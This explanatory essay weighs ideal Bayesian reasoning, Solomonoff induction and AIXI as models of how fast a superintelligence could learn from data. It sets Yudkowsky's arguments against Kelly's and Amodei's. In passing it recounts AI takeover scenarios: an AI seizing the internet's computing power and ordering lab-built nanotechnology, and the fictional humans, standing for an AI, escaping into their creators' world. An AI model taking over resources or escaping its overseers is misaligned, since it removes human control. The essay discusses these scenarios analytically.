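# Ideal Bayesian Reasoning as a Model of Superintelligence: Can Intelligence Alone Yield Rapid Discovery?

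## Bayesian reasoning and the ideal reasoner

Ideal Bayesian reasoning is a mathematical account of learning from data. Its reasoner starts with a probability for every hypothesis, revises them all by one fixed rule as data come in, and never runs short of memory or computing time. Some writers on AI risk use this reasoner as a picture of superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In a well-known 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. Other writers answer that discovery depends on data, experiments and computation, and that better thinking cannot replace them.

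How fast a superintelligence could discover things on its own depends on which camp is right, as do several scenarios in which it causes a catastrophe. Both camps use terms from the same small body of theory, which began with Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century and took its present form in the 1960s with the work of the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

### Odds and bits of evidence

A prior is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data in question. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two rival hypotheses. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds:

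$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the data *E* are under one hypothesis than under the other.

Another essay on the same website, *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, applies the rule to a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations, one of which wins. A black box always beeps at the winning combination and beeps at a losing one a quarter of the time. A beep is therefore four times as likely if the combination wins, so it raises a combination's odds of winning from 1:131,115,984 to 1:32,778,996. A beep from a second, independent box raises them to 1:8,194,749.

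Multiplying many likelihood ratios is awkward, so people who reason this way usually count evidence in powers of two. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis against its rivals, so a likelihood ratio of 4 is two bits and a ratio of 1,024 is ten. Combining independent observations then only requires adding their bits.

A hypothesis with prior odds of 1 to 2^20 (1 to 1,048,576) needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, supply exactly that, because 4^10 equals 2^20.

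| Observations | Bits of evidence | Odds for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 12 | 24 | 16 to 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 1,024 to 1 |

Ten observations raise the hypothesis's probability to only about 50 percent, and five more raise it above 99.9 percent. Most of the evidence therefore goes into singling out the hypothesis from the alternatives, and comparatively little into becoming sure of it. Yudkowsky builds on this in a companion essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. Finding the right answer among 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence, and a 20-bit test will leave around a hundred candidates. A hunch needs as much evidence as an explicit calculation, since a brain without that evidence could find the right candidate only by luck.

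The arithmetic assumes that the observations are independent. If the second box copies the first, it is as likely to beep for a losing ticket that made the first box beep as for the winning ticket. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the second beep adds no evidence.

A bit of evidence also differs from a bit of data, which is the 0 or 1 that a sensor records. A single yes-or-no signal, such as the beep, can provide more than one bit of evidence for a particular hypothesis, but averaged over its possible outcomes, it can convey at most one bit about which hypothesis is true. *That Alien Message* states the same limit by saying that nobody can expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

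Large likelihood ratios are still common. *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of Mark Xu telling someone his name. The prior odds that a given person is called "Mark Xu" are, generously, one to a million. After hearing his answer, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license says the same. The two words therefore supply a likelihood ratio of 20 million to 1, or about 24 bits of evidence. The listener can assign such likelihoods because a lifetime of earlier data has taught them the language and that people seldom lie about their names. Someone without that knowledge would learn very little from the same sounds.

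An ideal reasoner could in principle put a number on every such ratio, but the exact calculation is usually intractable, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on *amount of evidence*.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

The worked example assumed its prior odds. An ideal reasoner needs a way to set priors over infinitely many hypotheses before it has seen any evidence. It must give some hypotheses a higher probability than others, because any fixed probability above zero, assigned to infinitely many hypotheses, adds up to more than one.

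*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) based the head start on the length of computer programs. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints them. The first million binary digits of pi also come from a short program, although they look patternless. A million recorded coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the record, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

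"Simple" in this sense describes the rule, not the size of what the rule generates. A program that prints every whole number in turn is shorter than one that prints a particular thousand-digit number chosen at random. Likewise, a vast universe with compact laws can be simpler than a single messy photograph.

The simplicity prior gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, produce that program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 300-bit program starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 over a 310-bit one.

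More generally, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the theory, that if a model gives an outcome probability *p*, a coder can store that outcome in about log2(1/*p*) bits, and that valid code lengths can be converted back into probabilities. A good predictor is therefore a good compressor. By the same conversion, a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to write down starts with a weight of 2^(−20), roughly the prior odds in the worked example, and needs about 20 bits of evidence before it is a serious contender.

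Description length has two awkward features. It depends on the programming language, and no algorithm can compute it for every string.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction combines the simplicity prior and Bayes' rule into a complete method of prediction. It operates on a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode any record of observations, and works as follows.

1. Fix a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and list every program for it.
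2. Give each program the weight 2^(−length).
3. Run them all, and discard each program whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Predict the next digit with the programs that remain, each voting in proportion to its weight.

Step 3 is a simple case of Bayes' rule. A program that involves no chance gives the observed data a probability of either 1 or 0, so updating on the data either keeps the program at full weight or rules it out.

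In symbols, let *M*(*x*) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string *x*. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then

$$P(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

where *x*1 is the string *x* with a 1 added. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, attends to two details. To avoid double counting, he includes a program only if dropping its last bit would spoil the output. And some programs print *x* and then compute forever without printing anything more, which is why the denominator counts only the programs that go on to a next digit.

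Suppose the data are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. One prints "01" over and over and takes 12 bits. The other prints 010101 and then 1s forever, and takes 20 bits. (The lengths are invented.) The shorter program has 2^8 times the weight of the longer one, so the method predicts that the next digit is 0 with probability 256/257, or about 99.6 percent. The longer program keeps its small weight until that digit arrives. If the digit is a 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

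The ideal reasoner can also handle a world that involves chance. In an equivalent version, each hypothesis is a program that computes probabilities for the next digit, such as "1 with probability 0.7." Data then shift weight between hypotheses gradually and seldom rule one out completely.

### The error bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this method learns, and put a number on how much error it makes along the way. Assume that some computable process generates the data. Write μ_t for the true probability that digit *t* is a 1, given the digits before it, and *M*_t for the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns. Then

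$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

where *K*(μ) is the description length of the true process and 𝔼 is an average over the sequences the process might produce. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the bound in this form, up to an additive constant that depends on the choice of machine.

The bound holds because the true process is on the list of hypotheses, with a weight of about 2^(−*K*). The mixture of all hypotheses therefore assigns any stretch of data at least 2^(−*K*) times the probability that the true process assigns it. So the logarithm of the ratio of the true process's probability to the mixture's is at most *K* ln 2, however long the stretch. This logarithm is a sum of one term per digit, and on average each term is at least twice the squared error at that digit. The expected total squared error is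 therefore at most half of *K* ln 2.

For a true process with a description length of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of code, the total squared error over an endless stream is at most ½ × 0.693 × 1,000, or about 347. A prediction that misses the true probability by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so about 1,400 such predictions would reach this limit. After a million digits, the average squared error is at most 0.00035, which corresponds to a typical miss of less than 0.02.

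Errors are easier to count when the process is deterministic. If the method always guesses the digit with more total weight, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program has a weight of 2^(−1,000) and is never eliminated, so the method can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses in total. This agrees with the general result in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that the number of errors is on the order of the description length.

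Any predictor of a noisy process will make errors, even one that is given the true probabilities. Hutter bounds how many more errors Solomonoff induction makes than this informed predictor. If *E* is the informed predictor's expected number of errors, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than *H* + √(2*EH*) more, where *H* is at most about *K* ln 2. For the same 1,000-bit process with a million unavoidable errors, that is fewer than roughly 38,000 additional errors, an increase of under 4 percent.

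These strong results understandably appeal to people who expect a superintelligence to learn fast, because the total error made while learning a process depends on how complicated the process is, not on the length of the stream.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. A stream can follow one simple rule, then change to another at some arbitrary point in its first million digits. Specifying that point takes about 20 bits, so the description of the process is only a little longer than it would be without the change. The method may still be confidently wrong when the rule changes, which is consistent with the theorem.

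The bound on total error also concerns a single stream of data. Solomonoff considered a system that has answered many questions about algebra, until its errors are small, and then suddenly faces questions about linguistics. He explained that its errors increase again because a process able to answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that handles only algebra, which sharply raises the bound. Skill at predicting one source of data carries over to another only as far as the two share structure.

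The theorem also doesn't establish that the method finds the true laws behind the data. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of programs and never has to choose one. Two programs may embody quite different laws and still print the same digits forever, so no data from that stream can change their relative weights from those set by the prior. It seems plausible that the shortest program for a rich stream will often contain the true laws, because laws compress data very well. But that argument depends on what our world is like, and Solomonoff's proof doesn't supply it.

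For a machine that acts, the most important gap is between predicting what it will observe and predicting what its actions will cause. Someone who has watched a barometer for years can forecast rain from the needle, and would forecast just as well if they believed that pushing the needle causes storms. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that learning agents in general receive no evidence about what would have followed from actions they did not take, and usually do not learn to predict the value of those actions.

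### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI, a theoretical agent, in 2000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a combination of Solomonoff induction and reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to maximize reward. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. At each step, it picks the action with the highest expected total reward under a weighted mixture of all these programs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes this as following the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

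An ideal reasoner that can act may still fail to explore. AIXI explores when its current beliefs, which start from its prior, make exploring look worthwhile. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI never explores as long as its usual policy keeps yielding some minimum reward. Such an agent still learns to predict the part of the world it sees, but it may never discover that other parts offer more reward.

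AIXI is optimal on average. According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter, no other agent earns a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, though another agent may do better in any particular environment. They treat AIXI as the theoretical end point of machine intelligence. It is uncomputable, so every real system falls short of it.

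The difficulty is judging how far real reasoners fall short of the ideal. Genewein and colleagues give a reason to think the ideal is relevant to actual machines. One can view training a large model to predict internet-scale data as a resource-limited approximation to universal compression, and the approximation improves with scale. Yudkowsky gives another reason in *That Alien Message*. He argues that the limit Solomonoff induction sets on how much can be learned from data is far above anything human science has achieved, Einstein's work included, and that people who hear the word "limit" wrongly imagine one on a familiar scale.

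Goldberg and colleagues are more reserved. They judge that description length is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning, because it ignores how long a program runs and some of the theory's central properties fail once running time is considered. Genewein and colleagues also list constraints that more thinking cannot remove, including the finite precision of measurements and the time that physical experiments take. They concede that it is hard to tell from such a list whether a superintelligence could achieve any particular feat. This leaves open whether the ideal reasoner is a guide to what a real superintelligence could do with a little data, or only an upper limit on it.

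## The case that a superintelligence would need little data

People who treat the ideal reasoner as a guide to real machines think ordinary observations contain far more information than anyone has extracted from them. If so, a much better mind could learn the same things from much less data. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in three essays from 2007 and 2008, one a science-fiction story and two about Albert Einstein. Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new text.

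### The message in the stars

*That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Some brighten and others dim, so the changes form a string of binary digits. The changes stop after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photo.

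People first have to work out the format. Each run of 32 bits closely resembles the next, and the first two differ in only seven places. The message roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid of 256 rows, each with 512 cells of 32 bits. Neighboring cells resemble each other, as they would in a picture, but the resemblance is stronger along the rows than down the columns, which shouldn't happen in an ordinary flat picture.

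After years of work, two hypotheses survive. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a space with 3+2 dimensions, three of one sort and two of another. The other is that the grid encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Anyone can fit a complicated model to data they have already seen, so researchers occasionally show new students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students rediscover the same two hypotheses and don't find a better one.

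A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first four cells, or 128 bits, are consistent with small movements of the objects in the 3+2-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any leading cellular automaton. These few bits are enough to decide between the two hypotheses because their predictions were very different. The second grid also shows how fast the objects move, and physicists write equations for the motion. The third shows how the speeds change, and physicists have to make major revisions to the equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

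These humans have therefore worked out much of the mechanics of another universe from three grids, about 1.5 megabytes of data. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens who sent the message represent us. Yudkowsky added in the comments that the story's humans are only a fraction as smart as an early Bayesian AI would be. His claim about the third frame of a falling apple is similar, since three frames are the fewest that can reveal an acceleration.

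### How far away the limit is

Yudkowsky agrees that a finite amount of data can provide only limited information. Besides the limit of half the remaining probability per bit, he notes two others. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible. But he points out that a bound can still be enormous, as it is for the power output of a supernova.

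Some arithmetic supports him. If a good compressor could shrink the first grid a hundredfold, about 42,000 bits would remain, over a thousand times the 27 needed to single out one hypothesis among 100 million. Most of those bits would describe incidental details of the scene, such as where each object is, and would carry little information about the laws. But a tiny fraction of them would be plenty to identify a compact set of laws.

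Yudkowsky illustrates the true limit by imagining someone with infinite computing power who simulates every universe with simple physics and keeps those in which the stars seen from an Earth flicker in the observed order. Whatever the remaining universes have in common is probably true of the senders. Even the senders' choice of which star flickers next would be evidence about them.

He is much less sure how close any mind could come to this. He would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that nobody, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come remotely close to using its sensory data efficiently. He is cautious because he doesn't trust his ability to set limits on such a mind. His case requires only a lot of room to improve on Einstein, not a near-ideal reasoner. That room does seem to exist, but its size doesn't show how much of it a real machine would use.

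The same arithmetic shows how skill and data trade off. A learner who eliminates half the remaining candidates with each observation needs 27 observations to narrow 100 million candidates to one. A learner who eliminates a quarter each time needs 64, and one who eliminates 1 percent needs about 1,800. The least skilled learner needs almost 70 times as much data as the most skilled.

### What the people in the story already have

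The humans in the story have little data but a great deal of everything else. Nearly all of Earth's brainpower goes into the message, and there are ten years between grids. If one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, a population of six billion has six million of them, so each grid could get 60 million Einstein-years of thought. By the story's figures, half a billion human years pass in three of the aliens' days. A decade of human work therefore takes about five thousandths of a second on the aliens' clocks, so the progress looks fast only to the aliens. The story makes it plausible that an enormous amount of thinking can replace a lot of data, but this doesn't help a machine that can't do that much thinking.

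Readers also pointed out in the comments that the humans didn't learn from the grids alone. They had grown up among solid objects that move and collide, and they had thousands of years of science to draw on. One reader thought that Einstein's mind would go mad if it ran on a fast computer and received one frame per decade. Yudkowsky's essay answers part of this in advance by arguing that mathematicians invent geometries before physicists have any use for them, so minds in a different kind of universe would still think of projections. That seems right, but those minds would still need a rich world to grow up in.

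This objection weakens the claim about a few frames more than it weakens a forecast about real AI. As another reader pointed out, an AI with even read-only internet access would start with everything humanity has written down.

After millennia of studying the grids, the humans still don't fully know the physics of the aliens' universe. Later they read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments in them than the aliens had. At the end of the story, three alien days after the first conversation, the humans use what they know to escape into the aliens' world. So even in Yudkowsky's fiction, the humans get from good guesses to working technology after someone else has done laboratory work.

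### Why a correct hunch needs evidence

Real science is a better test than fiction, and Yudkowsky's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse to check whether the Sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. According to a famous story, when a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations didn't match the theory, he answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct."

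In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky defends this answer by applying his point about hunches to Einstein. Suppose it takes 29.3 bits of evidence to single out general relativity. Einstein wrote down the right equations, so he must have had at least that much. It would be a strange coincidence if he had exactly 29.5 bits, enough to notice the theory but not to give it a probability above about 55 percent. He probably had far more, especially since human brains use evidence inefficiently. So he could reasonably have been almost certain before anyone observed the eclipse.

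If this is right, scientists can have the evidence for a great discovery years before they accept it, and a better mind would notice it earlier.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists wrongly think they have the right theory, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that people do propose wrong theories, but not quintillions for every right one. He argued that even a ratio of ten to one would mean the good guessers had massive evidence.

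The numbers partly support him. If singling out a theory takes 29.3 bits and one proposal in eleven is right, then theorists have about 26 bits of evidence when they make a proposal, which is most of what they need, and only the last three or so come from luck. But a proposal from this group is still 91 percent likely to be wrong, so the track record doesn't give an individual theorist good reason to dismiss the test.

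One weakness of the coincidence argument is that scientists race to publish, so a theory often appears when there is only just enough evidence for it. A reader called JoshuaZ checked the argument against history in the discussion of *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance* (MinibearRex, 2011), a repost of the essay. Kepler's ellipses fit the argument well, because they matched the planetary data as soon as he tried them. Combustion doesn't fit, because chemists at first had about equal evidence for two theories, that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and that they take something from the air. It took careful weighing over a long time to decide between them. JoshuaZ expected the search for dark matter to be similarly slow, and concluded that Yudkowsky's pattern holds for much of the history of physics and astronomy but often fails elsewhere.

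### Elegant theories that failed

General relativity is also a hand-picked example. Other theories had brilliant supporters and great mathematical beauty, and were wrong.

In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are whirling rings in a frictionless fluid that fills all of space. *The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) traces the idea to a friend's demonstration of smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had already proved that rings in such a fluid last forever, which would explain why atoms are permanent. A ring can also vibrate only in certain ways, which might explain why each element gives off its own colors of light. Thomson thought that a sodium atom, which produces a double yellow line, might be two linked rings. Physicists, most of them British, worked on the theory for about two decades, but by about 1890 most had abandoned it, including Thomson.

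The appeal of the vortex theory of the atom was largely aesthetic. The physicist Albert Michelson said that it "ought to be true even if it is not." Kragh (2017) argues in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts* that the theory could in principle account for the spectrum and atomic weight of chlorine, but could have accounted for any other spectrum and weight just as well. In Bayesian terms, it spread its probability over so many outcomes that observing any one of them gave it almost no support.

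In the 1930s, Eddington himself tried to derive the constants of nature by pure reasoning. When measurements disagreed with his values, he insisted that the theory was correct and the experiments were at fault. He was as confident as Einstein is in the anecdote, but he was wrong. Such failures are easy to forget. Kragh, writing about the principle that whatever physical theory allows must exist, finds a failure for every success and thinks the successes are better known because those who succeeded write the history.

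Yudkowsky concedes much of this in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). He writes that people are remembered for reaching the truth first, and those who do tend to have used the least data, so their methods look more reliable than they are. He tells readers never to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. But he doesn't think chance can explain Einstein, who was right several times in a row in a very large space of theories.

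### How Einstein found general relativity

In the same essay, Yudkowsky explains how Einstein could have had enough evidence despite having so few experiments on gravity. Einstein learned what physical laws tend to be like from the laws physicists already knew, and used that to narrow down what a law of gravity could be. Every known law was therefore data for his prior over the "character of physical law."

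Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists keep adding corrections to Newton's theory, such as one for Mercury's orbit and another for clocks in airplanes. They find the simple equations that explain these corrections only at the end. People there would insist that not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence could have derived the equations from Mercury's orbit alone.

On our Earth, Einstein had quite a lot to go on:

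- **Equal masses.** An object's inertial mass is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. As far as anyone could measure, the two were equal.
- **Special relativity.** Einstein's own theory of 1905 had changed the physics of space and time, and Newton's theory of gravity didn't fit with it.
- **The Newtonian limit.** Newton's theory worked very well for planets and falling bodies, so any replacement had to agree with it wherever gravity is weak and speeds are low. This one requirement brought in centuries of astronomy.
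- **Mercury's orbit.** The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than astronomers could explain with Newton's theory.

The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was the most important clue. It was a coincidence in Newton's theory, but Einstein turned it into the principle that nobody inside a closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. Suppose measurements show that the masses agree to one part in 100 million. A theory that requires equality predicts this with certainty, while a theory that treats every ratio in some range as equally likely gives it a probability of around one in 100 million. This one fact, which every physicist knew, then provides about 27 bits of evidence for the first theory over the second. A rival theory could narrow the gap by adding equality as an assumption, which might lower its prior probability by only a few bits. The strength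 of the clue therefore depends on how natural that assumption would have seemed.

Once gravity is a matter of curved spacetime, there is little left to choose. Readers of *Einstein's Arrogance* discussed the point at length. If the equations must take the same form in all coordinates, and if they contain only the simplest suitable measure of curvature, they reduce to

$$a\,G + b\,T + c\,g = 0$$

where *G* describes curvature, *T* describes matter and energy, and *g* is the metric, which defines distances and times. Dividing by *a* leaves two unknown numbers. The measured strength of gravity fixes one, and the other is the cosmological constant, which affects the expansion of the universe. One reader objected that this is hindsight: physicists have since written down many more complicated alternatives, and Einstein's own first simple equation failed. Another said that nearly all the bits had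 gone into choosing curved geometry in the first place. That seems the best way to put it. The final equation is short because Einstein had already paid for the language that makes it short.

Einstein also made serious mistakes. Yudkowsky had written that Einstein completed years of armchair reasoning without making any error that took further experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrected him in the comments. From 1913 to 1915, Einstein gave up the requirement that the equations hold in all coordinates, because he had convinced himself with an argument that no such theory could work. One of his main reasons for returning to the requirement was that his substitute equations gave a shift in Mercury's orbit that was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Another reader added that Einstein's early prediction for the bending of starlight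 was also wrong, and that he was lucky that the first expeditions to measure it failed. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (van Dongen, 2021) likewise describes Einstein as testing his theory against Mercury while he developed it, with alternatives in circulation.

This weakens the example but doesn't invalidate it. Einstein did rely on data to correct his course, but it was a single number that astronomers had known for decades, so he needed no new experiment.

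The physicist Lee Smolin gives yet another account of this history in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015), drawing on historians who went through Einstein's notebooks page by page. They found eight years of hard, often frustrating work, full of rough approximations and simple examples. Marcel Grossmann taught Einstein the mathematics, and Michele Besso helped him interpret it. In Smolin's reading, a physical insight about gravity and acceleration guided the work, and Einstein himself spread the myth of a lone genius who followed beautiful equations.

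Smolin's account supports both sides. In 1915 nobody had observed black holes, gravitational waves or the expansion of the universe, and physicists had not even thought of most of what general relativity turned out to describe. It is hard to find a better example of someone learning so much from so little data. But several of Einstein's contemporaries were working on a more conventional theory of gravity within special relativity, and Smolin says it was consistent with all the data until the eclipse of 1919. Most astronomers expected to explain Mercury's orbit in some other way, perhaps with an undiscovered planet. General relativity was also atypical. Experimenters had found many of the characteristic quantum phenomena before physicists formulated quantum mechanics in 1925.

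Einstein's later career is perhaps the most telling evidence, because we can compare it with earlier work by roughly the same thinker. From about 1920 until his death in 1955, he looked for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He now trusted mathematical simplicity to guide him, and van Dongen notes that he usually worked without any concrete empirical input. He tried extra dimensions and more general geometries, and every version failed. Smolin blames the lack of a new physical principle like the one that had guided Einstein to general relativity.

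Yudkowsky's own argument about hunches predicts this failure, and it also applies to a superintelligence. A superintelligence could do what Einstein did in 1915 only on problems where the existing data point to the answer, and Einstein, at least, couldn't tell in advance which ones those were.

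## The case that intelligence is limited by data, experiment and the pace of the world

Many important problems differ from gravity in 1915 because nobody has yet collected the data that would point to the answer. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that anyone who thinks about a problem smartly enough can solve it.

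### Thinkism

Kelly argues against the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they quickly solve every technical problem. He quotes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears, though he thinks machines smarter than people are probably possible and could arrive well before 2045.

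Kelly's main example is aging. He says that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. Scientists need experiments to get those data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer may one day simulate a cell much faster than the cell lives, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual speed. Kelly makes the same argument about physics, saying that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles.

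An AI that doesn't run experiments or build prototypes "can have thoughts but not results," he writes. He expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that it will produce many discoveries in the first minute, day or year.

In Bayesian terms, if two theories of aging predict everything in the literature equally well, no amount of thinking about the literature will change their relative odds. Kelly doesn't estimate how often this happens, though, and existing results may already rule out most theories of aging without anyone noticing. The claim about colliders also seems too strong as a general rule about physics, since Einstein learned a great deal about gravity from decades-old measurements.

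A shorter, later version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that people overrate IQ even within science, where success often goes to the most imaginative or persistent researchers rather than the smartest. This is a weaker objection to superintelligence, because a superintelligent system would presumably surpass people in imagination too, and its owners could keep it working on a problem for as long as they liked. Kelly's points about data and experience don't depend on equating intelligence with IQ.

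### Discoveries that came late

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, concedes that science needs experiments but argues that people have often had everything they needed for a discovery and still taken centuries to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC, used some 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun, the Moon and five planets. More than 1,400 years passed before anyone built a mechanism of similar complexity. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until 1665.

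These examples vary in quality, and the balloon is probably the best. The essay also claims a delay of 2,550 years between inoculation in India and modern vaccination, but it seems to have mistaken a text from the eighth century AD for one from the eighth century BC. Microscopes and gears needed skilled glassmakers and metalworkers as well as a good idea, and the essay allows that Greek civilization may have been too small or unstable to keep producing such machines. The examples do show that some discoveries come late for lack of thought. But we can recognize a missed discovery only after someone has made it, so we can't infer from these examples what share of today's open problems remain unsolved for the same reason.

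The essay's other argument is that more intelligent or more specialized minds need less information. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to store. Picking out one face among 4,096 famous ones takes 12 bits of evidence, so the result is not paradoxical. *Think Twice* suggests that a mind with equally specialized abilities for scientific data might make breakthroughs from surprisingly little of it. That may be so, but the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like and had seen faces all their lives. A mind new to a field would have to get the equivalent knowledge from somewhere.

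An AI could also run experiments faster, shrink them, run many at once and choose better ones. Laboratory robots can already test 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. The essay suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but gives no example.

It then imagines a mind that runs ten million times as fast as a human one, and argues that Kelly's "calendar time" would mean little to such a mind. I am cautious about saying which side this number supports.

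To such a mind, a one-day cell culture would seem to take about 27,000 years. It would probably run out of useful things to think about long before the result arrived, and waiting would take up almost all of the project's time.

### What extra accuracy is worth

Even where the data exist, getting better at using them may bring less and less benefit. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays $1 million if some disaster happens, and customers will pay at most $100,000 for it. If the insurer is 90 percent sure that a customer is safe, the expected payout equals the price, so the policy earns nothing on average. More confidence makes it profitable:

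| Confidence that the customer is safe | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $0 | |
| 99% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |

Each row cuts the chance of error tenfold, and each cut is worth a tenth as much as the one before. If other uses of intelligence have similarly diminishing returns, a superintelligence might be far better than people at prediction but gain rather little from it.

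But the result depends on the kind of task. The insurer makes one bet at a time, and the price caps the profit. Suppose instead that a project has 1,000 steps, all of which have to succeed. Its chance of success is about 1 in 23,000 if each step is 99 percent reliable, 37 percent at 99.9 percent, and 90 percent at 99.99 percent. Cutting errors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is worth almost nothing to the insurer compared with the previous cut, but it makes the long project feasible. Prediction is also only one part of intelligence, and an insurer who thinks of a new business isn't limited by the profit on this policy.

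### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people should ask how much extra intelligence would help in each field. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments.

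Amodei rejects the idea that this country would transform the world in seconds or days, but finds it equally implausible that the country would add very little because data or society set the pace. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, progress depends on whatever is still scarce when intelligence is abundant. He lists five factors that could be scarce.

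One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware operate at their own speeds, and a project often needs a series of experiments, each building on the last. Another limit is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

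Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, a forecaster who measures the starting point 1,000 times more precisely can predict only about ten days further ahead. Humans impose constraints too, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws limit how fast signals travel and how much computation fits into a given space.

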